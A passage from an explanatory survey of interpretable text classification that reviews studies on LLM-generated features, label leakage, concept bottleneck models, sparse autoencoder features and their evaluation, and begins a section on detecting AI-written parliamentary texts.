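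### Exact weights and unchecked answers

Suppose a sentiment classifier has a constant of −1.0, a weight of +1.5 for "Does the reviewer praise the food?" and a weight of +1.2 for "Does the reviewer praise the staff?" For "The soup was good and the waiter remembered us", two yes answers give a logit of 1.7 and a probability of 0.85 that the review is positive. If the language model misses the compliment to the waiter, the logit is 0.5 and the probability 0.62. The explanation then shows no contribution from praise for the staff, which is accurate for the regression even though the review does praise the waiter.

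The built-in explanation is therefore perfectly faithful to only one of the classifier's two steps. Deletion tests miss wrong answers, just as they miss wrong names for latent features. The chance of at least one wrong answer also grows with the number of features. With ten features, if each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten answers are right for only about 60% of texts.

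Some definitions allow more than one answer for the same comment. One emotion feature is "Contains direct second-person hostile address: you're, you people, you all", but the comment "you're so kind" contains a listed phrase and no hostility. Another feature treats "not great" as a sign of sarcasm, though it is usually plain criticism. Butler and colleagues told the language model to write features that it could check from specific words or patterns and to avoid subjective judgment. Several of the resulting features are nearly lexical, but the explanation doesn't show whether the model looked for the listed words or judged the meaning.

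Butler and colleagues recommend checking the answers separately from the final accuracy, but they report no such check. HELOC would have been a good dataset to check first, since a program could calculate the right answer for every threshold.

Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, compared two features with other tools. They used Llama 2, a language model from 2023, to assess the abstracts of 2,000 research articles that experts had graded from 1 (best) to 5. One feature, the presence of grammar errors, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the results of LanguageTool, a grammar checker. But it had a correlation of 0.22 with the experts' grades, while the checker's results had practically none (−0.004).

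Balek and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model captures something relevant that the standard tool misses. It may, but that something is probably not grammar. The model's answers could have reflected the general quality of the writing or of the research. Grammar checkers also make mistakes, especially with technical terms, which may account for part of the low correlation. The other feature, how accessible the abstract is, had a correlation of 0.12 with a standard formula for text difficulty, although the correlation should have been negative, since more accessible abstracts should be less difficult. The prompt asked about clarity and the formula counts long words, so the two may measure different things.

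A misleading name matters more when people act on it. Balek and colleagues used the features to derive advice for authors. According to one rule, removing grammar errors and making the research replicable would move 11% of all the articles from a bad grade to a good one. Such a rule rests on a correlation, so changing the text might not change the grade even if the features are accurate. If the "grammar" feature doesn't measure grammar, there is even less reason to expect that correcting the grammar would help.

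### Features that contain the label

In a second procedure, Balek and colleagues had GPT-4o propose the features and GPT-4o mini fill in the values. On one task, sorting food recall reports by type of hazard, the classifier reached 93% accuracy, compared with 91% for TF-IDF. According to SHAP, the most important feature for the class "biological" was "hazard type: biological", the language model's guess at the label.

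This explanation is circular, since it amounts to classifying the report as a biological hazard because it concerns a biological hazard. The prompt allowed the language model to extract values that match the label if the text implied them. The language model was therefore partly classifying the reports itself, with a readable model applied to its output. Balek and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy without this feature, so how much the other features contributed is unknown.

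They also asked 41 people to rate the relevance of 100 proposed features across five datasets, and the participants judged only four to be clearly irrelevant. But the participants did not rate the language model's answers, and a feature that repeats the label is bound to look relevant.

The problem is easy to spot in a feature named "hazard type", but harder to notice when a feature carries information about the label that its name doesn't suggest. Researchers call this information leakage. Suppose that 20 of 50 positive reviews and 5 of 50 negative ones praise the staff. If the language model identifies these reviews correctly, a classifier that uses only this feature gets 20 + 45 = 65 reviews right. Now suppose the general tone influences the language model, and it answers yes for 45 of the positive reviews and the same 5 negative ones. Half of the yes answers are now false, which lowers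 description accuracy but raises the number of reviews the classifier gets right to 90.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an extreme example from image recognition. They sorted photographs into 100 classes using scores for named concepts, then replaced the names with random strings of letters or with terms from Roman law. Accuracy was still above 85%. These classifiers turn an image into a list of numbers *f*(*x*), multiply it by one matrix to get the concept scores and by another to get the class scores:

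$$W_f\,W_c\,f(x)=W f(x)$$

The two matrices are equivalent to a single matrix, so the classifier can work regardless of what the concepts mean. For example, suppose an image has two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, and the correct class depends only on *a*. If the score for "jurisprudentes" is *a* + *b* and the score for "fifth" is *a* − *b*, half of each score adds up to *a*. Both concepts then receive a weight of 0.5, although neither has anything to do with the image.

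Tapli and colleagues propose putting a non-linear step between the image's numbers and the concept scores, which stops the matrices from merging. They also propose measuring, before training, how selectively a set of concepts responds to the images. The non-linear step doesn't by itself guarantee that a concept's score measures the concept, because a language model's answers are already non-linear and can still leak.

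Limiting the answers to yes or no reduces how much information can leak, but ten answers can still form 1,024 patterns, more than enough to encode the four labels in AG News. Butler and colleagues' answering prompt omits the labels but contains all ten features at once. For AG News, these mention sports terminology, financial terms and scientific research, so the model could easily infer the topics. Asking about each feature separately would make leakage less likely but would take ten times as many calls. One could also test for leakage by substituting irrelevant features, such as "Does the text mention Roman law?", and checking whether accuracy stays suspiciously high.

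### Concept bottlenecks for text

A concept bottleneck is a classifier that must base its predictions on a layer of named features, or concepts. Early versions needed people to choose the concepts and label training examples for each one. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) describes several newer designs for text that avoid this work. Text Bottleneck Models use concepts expressed in ordinary language, which language models often propose or refine. CB-LLM uses concepts generated in advance for each class.

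Gated Concept Adapters reverse the order, so that the network learns its features first and language models name them afterwards. Small modules attached to several layers of a transformer turn each word's activity into a short list of concept values. A gate then scales each value by a number between 0 and 1, and the results are averaged over the text with learned weights. The final decision uses only these averages. For label *k*, the contribution of concept *j* at layer *ℓ* is

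$$\text{support}_{k,\ell,j}=a_{k,\ell}\;c_{\ell,j}\;w_{k,j}$$

where *c* is the concept's average value, *w* its weight for the label, and *a* the weight of the layer. Together with a constant, these contributions add up to the logit. But the layer weights depend on the concept values too, so removing one concept can change the contributions of others.

Ranjbar and colleagues compared two versions against unrestricted transformers. In one, they trained the transformer and the concept layer together. In the other, they first trained the transformer on the task without restrictions, then froze it and trained a concept layer on top.

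| Task and measure | Unrestricted | Trained together | Concept layer added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions with 28 labels, average F1 | 52.3 | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| AG News, accuracy | 94.8 | 94.4 | 95.1 |
| Toxic comments, F1 for the main label | 71.6 | 70.8 | – |

CB-LLM reached 94.5% on AG News in a single run by Ranjbar and colleagues, so concept bottlenecks barely reduced performance on news topics. On emotions, joint training lowered the score by 6.4 points, with the largest losses on rare labels. The ten yes-or-no features reached only 81.3% on AG News, but they came from 400 training texts, while the classifiers here had 108,000, so the difference can't be attributed to the kind of feature alone.

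Adding the concept layer afterwards cut the loss on emotions to 1.4 points. However, the transformer had already learned to separate the labels, much as fine-tuning had arranged BERT's 768 numbers in the translation experiments, so the concept layer may pass on the prediction even if its concepts aren't meaningful. Ranjbar and colleagues checked the concept names only for the jointly trained version, so we don't know whether the more accurate version's names are as good.

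To test whether the decision depends on the concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues set the ten that most supported a label to zero. On GoEmotions, this lowered the label's probability by an average of 28 percentage points in the version trained together, while doing the same to ten random concepts lowered it by 0.1. But the drop was larger, at 37 points, in a control network of similar design trained without any pressure to form distinct concepts. The final decision has no input except the concepts, so a large drop shows only that some concepts matter much more than others. Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading the drop as a measure of interpretability.

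The names were less reliable. Two language models proposed them from the words and examples that activated each concept most, and a third made the final choice. An automated check accepted 65% of 300 names as well supported by the evidence. One name that failed was "Politics", given to a concept whose evidence included "knee", "Champions League" and "Manchester United". Sparse autoencoder features can have the same problem because they also get their descriptions afterwards.

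Other ways to recover lost accuracy also have drawbacks. Tapli and colleagues train the final layer to imitate an unrestricted classifier. Some earlier designs add unnamed features that bypass the concepts, which leaves part of each decision unexplained. Adding individual words as features keeps everything readable but makes the list much longer. When Balek and colleagues predicted whether articles on coronaviruses would be cited often, accuracy was 59.7% with the language model's features, 62.5% with TF-IDF and 65.3% with both. Barlier and Skrlj also got their best results by combining language-model features with TF-IDF and embeddings, but embeddings have no readable names.

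### Whether concepts help people decide

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested concept bottlenecks with 705 people in two studies. In the first, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The second used photographs of two species of sparrow.

The email classifier used six concepts. "Problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction" pointed to fraud, while "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request" pointed to a legitimate email. Each person judged ten emails, eight of which the classifier had labelled correctly. People got no help, saw the classifier's label, saw the label and the detected concepts, or saw both and could switch concepts on and off to see whether the label changed.

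| Help | People's accuracy, emails (%) | People's accuracy, birds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and adjustable concepts | 83 | 83 |

With the emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, but the differences among them were not significant. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. Judging by the overall figures, both groups were right on about 87% of the emails that the classifier labelled correctly. The concepts seem to have helped people notice errors without making them distrust correct labels. In the hotel reviews, by contrast, highlighted words had made people follow the classifier more often even when it was wrong.

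This evidence is encouraging but fragile. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the wrong labels came from a pool of six emails. Bogani and colleagues also removed the senders' addresses, because these could have revealed the answer without the concepts. People who can see the address may find the concepts less useful.

Adjusting the email concepts didn't improve people's accuracy. People were more likely to change concepts that differed from the dataset's annotations (22%) than concepts that matched them (9%). But their accuracy was 82% on emails where they changed something and 83% where they didn't, and 36% of people never changed anything.

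One reason may be that the email concepts are vague. Two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in the selected emails and agreed on only 74% of them, compared with 90% for the birds. The dataset's annotations came from language models that had seen examples labelled by experts. The detector trained on these annotations missed most instances of one of the six concepts, finding only about 5 of the 67 emails marked as asking people to open an attachment. This failure barely showed in the classifier's accuracy, which was 92.3% on the test emails, compared with 93% when it used the dataset's annotations instead of its own detections.

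In the bird study, people were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. Those who changed at least one concept were right 86% of the time overall, significantly more than the 79% for people who saw only the label. This is the main evidence that adjustable concepts can improve on a label alone. The people who changed concepts may have been more motivated to begin with, although leaving out inactive participants made no difference in the email study. A striped chest is also easier to check than an "operational tone", so the result may not carry over to concepts in text.

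## Sparse autoencoder features on 113 classification tasks

Concept bottlenecks make a classifier interpretable by restricting it, which can reduce accuracy. Another approach is to leave the network unchanged and look for interpretable features in its activations.

Reading that activity directly rarely works. BERT represents each token as 768 numbers, and any one of them may rise for sports scores, legal terms and closing quotation marks. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more features than they have numbers. Each feature has a direction, a particular combination of all the numbers, and the directions overlap. If the hypothesis is right, unit 2,117 from the first section has no name because it contributes to many features.

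### Topic models and the intruder test

People had trouble interpreting learned features long before transformers. In topic models, such as those Borah and colleagues used to sort German paragraphs, each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and researchers usually name it after its most probable words. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) noted in *Reading Tea Leaves* that researchers typically assumed these topics were meaningful, and tested that assumption with large user studies.

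One of their tests was word intrusion, which Mayhew (2013) explains in slides also titled *Reading Tea Leaves*. A person sees six words in random order and tries to pick the intruder. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the intruder is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Almost anyone can spot "goalkeeper" among "menu", "waiter", "soup", "dessert" and "table". If the topic's words have no clear connection, people can only guess, and they will be right about one time in six.

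Chang and colleagues found that topic models with better predictions of new text may have less meaningful topics. Predictive accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether people could understand a model's topics.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the overlapping directions. It is a small additional network that receives the activity *x* of one layer for one token and has to reproduce it from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active. It first calculates the activity *z* of every feature:

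$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})$$

In the simplest version, *f* sets negative values to zero. The SAE then adds up one direction *d* per feature, scaled by that feature's activity:

$$\hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

Training adjusts the weights *W*, the constants *b* and the directions to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

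The first term is the error in reproducing the activity, and the second is a penalty on active features. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or 2.0 times the third. Both combinations reproduce it exactly, but the feature activities sum to 2.8 with the first two features and 2.0 with the third alone, so the penalty is lower for the single feature.

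Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once. Both kinds are trained without labels or a list of concepts, so their features start out unnamed.

### Descriptions written by a language model

An SAE can have a million features, so language models usually write the descriptions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a common procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, up to 15 texts on which a feature was most active and asked it to describe what the feature responds to. A separate copy of GPT-4o mini then received the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The score was the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give 0.5.

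The simulation score in its original form also tests strength, since it is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

A description can score well on such tests and still be too broad. If a feature is active only on basketball scores and its description is "sport", all 50 active texts will be about sport and few of the 50 random ones will be, so the description will score close to 1. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) also warn in *FADE* that simulation scores tend to favour broad descriptions. From descriptions of units in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from 2024, they selected the 10% with the highest simulation scores. Other measures of description quality were barely higher in this group than in the whole sample, and the units' strong activity was less specific to the described concept.

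The 2025 paper *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* returns to the intruder test, which doesn't require descriptions of the features. A language model sees five numbered texts, four that activate a feature and one that activates only other features, and has to pick out the intruder. Guessing would be right one time in five. A high score means that the four texts have something recognisable in common, but a person reading an explanation still needs a name for what they share.

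### Adding SAE classifiers to a developer's options

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features make better classifiers. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a historical figure was male, whether one sentence entails another and whether a tweet expresses happiness. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, a language model Google released in 2024, and recorded the layer 20 activations for the last token, which can carry information about everything before it.

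Each SAE classifier was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts. Each SAE had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features. Five baseline methods used the raw activity instead: logistic regression, a regression on a compressed version of the activity, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. The measure was AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

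A developer can try several methods and keep the one that scores best on validation texts held back from training. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated this choice twice for each task, once with only the baselines and once with the SAE classifiers added. With up to 1,024 training texts, an SAE classifier scored best on the validation texts in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average score on the test texts.

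The SAE classifiers had lower average scores than the baselines in a direct comparison, so lucky validation scores were not the only reason for the fall. Adding the SAE classifiers brought no significant gain on Llama-3.1-8B either.

Using more SAE features raised the score on almost every task, as did using SAEs that allow more features to be active at once. Both changes make an explanation longer. The 16-feature classifiers would be the easiest to read, but they were not the most accurate, even among SAE classifiers.

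### Poor training data and unfamiliar texts

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE features to help most when the training data were poor, because a classifier that starts from meaningful features should need less evidence. They reduced the training set to as few as two texts, varied the share of "yes" texts from 5 to 95%, and reversed up to half of the training labels. SAE classifiers had no meaningful advantage on average under any of these conditions.

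The results for very small training sets are hard to interpret because many methods had perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE classifiers. They therefore often chose an SAE classifier without evidence that it was better. For reversed labels, they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, since validation texts with wrong labels would be a bad basis for choosing.

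They made the same direct comparison on eight tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language. The SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to decide whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature with the description "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. The feature was not active on the French phrase. The description fitted the English texts well, but anyone who relied on it would have expected the feature to work in French too.

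Irrelevant features explained little of this failure. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, then kept only the top one. This raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for another task, far less than the AUC had dropped when the texts were changed.

Some descriptions were wrong. The best feature for deciding whether a place is in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The best feature for recognising headlines from the Obama years had an AUC of 0.782 and, according to its description, responded to strings of numbers. That description may be accurate, and the feature's correlation with those headlines may be spurious.

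### A study that reached the opposite conclusion

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found that SAE features worked better than both word counts and raw activity. They used models from the same Gemma 2 family, with publicly available SAEs, on tasks such as recognising toxic comments and prompts meant to bypass a chatbot's safety rules.

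They added up each feature's activity over all the tokens of a text and turned the total into a yes or no:

$$F_i=\sum_t f_{t,i},\qquad B_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } F_i>1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *f* is the activity of feature *i* at token *t*. A feature with activity 0.4 on three tokens has a total of 1.2 and counts as present. A logistic regression then used the yes-or-no values of all the features. On toxic comments in several languages, its F1 scores were roughly 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a classifier using the raw activity of the last token.

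| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 113, on many subjects | A few, mostly about safety |
| Tokens behind the SAE features | The last one | All of them |
| SAE features in the classifier | 16 or 128 | All, from 16,000 to 131,000 |
| Tokens behind the raw-activity baseline | The last one | The last one |
| Other baselines | Four more methods using raw activity | TF-IDF |
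| Main result | SAE features slightly worse | SAE features usually better |

The most important difference is probably which tokens each classifier used. Gallifant and colleagues' SAE classifier used features from the whole text, while their raw-activity baseline used only the last token. An insult near the beginning of a comment can strongly activate a feature there but may leave only a trace at the last token. The comparison with TF-IDF is fairer in this respect, since TF-IDF also covers the whole text. But it shows only that a language model's activity contains more useful information than word counts do, not that an SAE improves on the raw activity.

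Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation. Their SAE classifiers beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of tasks when they used each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text, up from 2.2%. When the baselines could also combine information from all tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage disappeared. These percentages would fit 9, 1 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper mentions 60, so the comparison rests on a small number of wins.

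The number of features may also matter. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that their full set keeps information that a small selection loses, but their results are mixed. When they trained on one language and tested on another, the full set had the highest peak scores, while small selections had a higher average and varied less. Converting each feature's activity to a yes-or-no value is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since Kantamneni and colleagues tried it and found no significant benefit.

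A classifier with weights for 16,000 features also has the problem that Ribeiro and colleagues saw in long lists of words. Summing over tokens is another complication, because a feature's total is more likely to exceed 1 in a long text.

### Autoencoders that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs can get high readability scores without learning much, which would make those scores less impressive. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. One version had fixed random directions, so it could learn only when to activate each feature. Another had fixed random weights for deciding when a feature is active and learned mainly the directions. In the mildest version, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

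On activity from Gemma-2-2B, the partly random SAEs had main scores close to those of fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying texts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found the network's own features.

The mildest version is less random than it may appear. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

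$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

where *r* is the random start and *u* is any direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose *u*. In this model's space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature of the network, while *d* can reach about 0.6. An SAE of this kind can therefore learn a great deal.

The stricter versions scored lower than trained SAEs on the editing test, at 0.57 to 0.63 against 0.72 to 0.74. With random weights for deciding when features are active, only about 30% of the features had a description score above 0.7. The versions differed least on classification with a single feature, where at one setting the SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a class by chance, so finding one feature that predicts a label well is weak evidence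 that the network represents that label as a feature.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. They recovered mostly common features. A developer looking for a rare cause of errors has reason to worry, although real features are correlated and the artificial ones were independent.

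### Features that miss matching texts

The texts that activate a feature don't show which texts it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The language model gets only the example texts, not a description of the feature, so a bad description can't affect the result.

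In an SAE with a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had a description score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check that the new texts were similar to the original examples, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with those examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

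Only 6% of the features with good descriptions were this unreliable. The figure for the whole SAE could be higher or lower, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that needed a long context, which together made up 79% of the features. Average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive when a more specific one such as "algebra" is active.

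A "harmful request" feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 would miss half of all harmful requests. When it does, a reader of the explanation will naturally conclude from the inactive feature that the text contains no harmful request.

### Good features with bad descriptions

A feature can be consistent even if its description is poor. *FADE* distinguishes inconsistent features from poor descriptions using four measures. Clarity is whether the feature activates on texts that a language model writes from the description. Responsiveness is whether the feature activates more on natural texts that express the concept than on other texts. Purity is whether the feature activates strongly only when the concept is present. The last measure is whether changing the feature makes the model write more about the concept. Puri and colleagues call this faithfulness, but the table calls it "effect on output"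 because it concerns the feature's effect on generated text, not the accuracy of an importance score.

For clarity, they compare every text written from the description with every random text:

$$G=\bigl|\,2\,P(a_c>a_n)-1\,\bigr|$$

Here *P* is the share of pairs in which the written text has the higher activity. *G* is 0 when *P* is one half and 1 when the written text has the higher activity in every pair. A clarity of 0.57 means that the written text has the higher activity in about 79% of pairs, or the lower activity in about 79% if the feature responds in the opposite direction.

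| Features of Gemma-2-2B | Source of description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
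| SAE with 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Neuronpedia is a public website with descriptions of SAE features. Puri and colleagues wrote better descriptions for the same SAEs, partly by improving the prompt, and clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57 and from 0.29 to 0.46, so the descriptions were at least part of the problem. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described only as "belt", so most texts written from that description failed to activate it.

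SAE features were purer than single units but had lower clarity. Puri and colleagues suspect that narrow features need more precise descriptions, which are harder for language models to write. This would also explain why the larger SAE did worse. Splitting "sport" into hundreds of finer features makes each one more consistent, but the reader then needs an exact description of which part of sport each one covers.

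### Predicting a class and affecting the output

Kantamneni and colleagues built a new linear classifier with SAE features as its input, so its weights are a faithful built-in explanation even if the features are poorly named. An SAE can also help explain an existing network, but a feature may then correlate with the network's output without affecting it, as with the probes in the section on text difficulty.

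*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example. A network has two internal numbers that are always equal, and its output is the second one. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not affect the output.

Guo and colleagues looked for such cases in four language models that completed answers. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the SAE feature with the strongest statistical association barely changed that probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, but the overall results show the same pattern. They predicted the effect of switching off individual features from a linear probe and from the gradient. For features that had an effect,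 the gradient gave the right direction in 91 to 97% of cases and the probe in 17 to 35%.

The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because it used activity only at the final token. Many of the features were active only earlier in the text, and for these the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. Their results therefore show only in part that statistical association misleads. The gradient also became unreliable for changes much larger than a feature's normal activity.

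Although these were not text-classification tasks, the lesson applies to text classifiers too. Anyone using SAE features to explain a classifier should switch off the top features and see whether the label or its probability changes. Computing the gradient along a feature's direction, as in TCAV, is a first check that takes less compute.

### When an SAE can stand in for the network

Even a well-tested feature explains only the part of the activity that the SAE reproduces. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the activity at one layer of a language model with the SAE's version and let the remaining layers run as usual. They measured how well the altered model predicted the next token and derived a limit on the original model's loss *R*(*M*), its average prediction error in bits:

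$$R(M)\le R(h)+\epsilon+\Delta\,\eta$$

*R*(*h*) is the loss with the SAE in place, using only features that appeared in a separate sample of text. *ε* is the average difference in loss between the original and the SAE version. *η* is the share of texts that need a feature from outside the sample, and *Δ* is the largest difference such a text could make. The SAE passes if the limit is below the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability.

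For Llama-3-8B that loss is 16.97 bits. At layer 16, the three terms are 10.72, 5.45 and 0.88, which add up to 17.05, so the SAE narrowly fails. These figures leave out an allowance for chance, which shrinks as the number of test texts grows.

| Layer (of 32) | Loss with the SAE (bits) | Same top prediction as the original (%) | Passes with enough test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 0.8 | No |
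| 12 | 12.1 | 14.7 | No |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18.1 | No |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36.2 | Yes |
| 24 | 7.9 | 46.6 | Yes |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67.0 | Yes |

The original model's loss was 5.3 bits. SAEs in later layers reproduced the model's activity better, and the layers after them amplified their errors less. GPT-2 Small, a much older model, showed little difference between layers, so developers can't assume that late layers are always best.

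The test is easy to pass. At layer 20 the SAE passes even though the altered model's top prediction matches the original's only 36% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal intend the test only as a check on predictions, not on whether the features are readable or have the right causes. They also kept only the 64 most active features in each case. Not every SAE was trained to work that way, so this limit may have caused some of the damage. An equivalent check for a text classifier would be to insert the SAE's version of the activity and count how many labels change.

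### Finding faults instead of improving accuracy

Supporters of SAEs can reply that accuracy was never the purpose. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, argues that the negative results come from tasks where the concept is known in advance. If a developer already has labels for "toxic", a classifier trained directly on them will learn what predicts them. An SAE may be more useful when the developer does not know what to look for, for example when an unsuspected property of the text biases a model.

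Kantamneni and colleagues' own experience partly supports this. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE feature seemed to respond to bad grammar and often disagreed with the labels. Many of those labels turned out to be wrong, about 25% of a sample of 1,000 by the majority vote of three language models. On another dataset, of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a punctuation feature revealed that ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop.

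They later found that ordinary logistic regression could reveal both faults. Its predictions differed from many of the same grammar labels, and when they ran the other classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was most active on punctuation. But they had first noticed both faults through the SAE. Checking for a suspected fault with a simple tool is easier than suspecting it in the first place, and an SAE also splits a classifier's evidence into several features that a person can inspect separately.

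Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) apply this idea to a classifier's errors with SAEfarer, a tool they describe in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their example is a BERT model that sorts AG News articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. They trained an SAE with 6,144 features on the model's activations, with eight features active for each token. For every feature, SAEfarer collects the articles that activate it and counts their predicted and true labels. A developer who wants to know why the classifier mistakes technology articles for business can rank the features by how often that mistake occurs in the articles that activate them.

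The features include ones for sports statistics, hostages, Nintendo consoles and emotions about the economy. Each comes with example passages, and users can type their own text to see whether it activates the feature.

Five PhD students who worked on explaining machine learning tried the tool for half an hour. They generally liked it and found the rankings helpful. But the tool showed only short passages, so when a feature had a high error rate, they couldn't always tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Some features had no clear meaning, or did not respond as expected to the students' own sentences. The study didn't measure whether the students found real faults.

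The rankings treat weak and strong activity alike, which is a weakness because a feature's name usually fits only the strong activity. One feature responded most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to international conflict in general. Another responded to the Space Shuttle and, weakly, to the verb "shuttled". A feature's error rate may therefore depend mostly on texts that its name does not fit.

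Rare features can also reach the top by chance. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6% of articles, and 1,000 features are each active on only five articles. Even if none of the features is related to the errors, about 32 will have an error rate of 40% or more. Requiring each feature to be active on a minimum number of articles would help, as would checking the top features on new articles.

Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show correlation, not causation, so a feature linked to an error is only a possible cause to investigate. They did not compare the features with a simpler list of ordinary words ranked by the error rate of the articles that contain them. That list would probably identify "Nintendo" just as well, but it would be less likely to identify emotions about the economy, which writers express in many different words. Giving developers each list in turn and counting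 the faults they correctly identify would show how much the SAE adds.

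## Detecting AI-written text with style counts, words and learned features

Schools, journals and websites use detectors to decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A wrong result can damage a student's or scholar's career, so anyone accused because of a detector's result has good reason to ask which features produced it. Researchers have built detectors from words, counts of stylistic properties and SAE features, which makes the three kinds of explanation easier to compare here than in most tasks.

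### Word weights in parliamentary texts

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) uses single words and two-word sequences to look for AI writing in written statements to the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish parliament. The study started with 1,400 human-written texts per language from before ChatGPT existed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, summarised each text and then, in a new session, wrote a full text from the summary. For half of the UK texts, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the full text instead. The human and AI texts therefore cover the same subjects, which leaves less room for the topic shortcuts that BERT learned in translated German.

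The classifier adds up one weight per feature:

$$s=\alpha+\sum_i w_i f_i$$

Here *f* is the value of feature *i* in the text, *w* its weight and *α* a constant. The classifier labels the text as AI if *s* is zero or more. To set a feature's starting weight, Suvanto and colleagues count how often it occurs in the AI and human training texts, subtract the human count from the AI count, and divide the result by the sum of the two counts. A word that occurs 90 times in AI texts and 10 times in human ones starts at +0.8. Training then lowers the weights of features in human paragraphs misclassified as AI and raises the weights of features in AI paragraphs misclassified as human.

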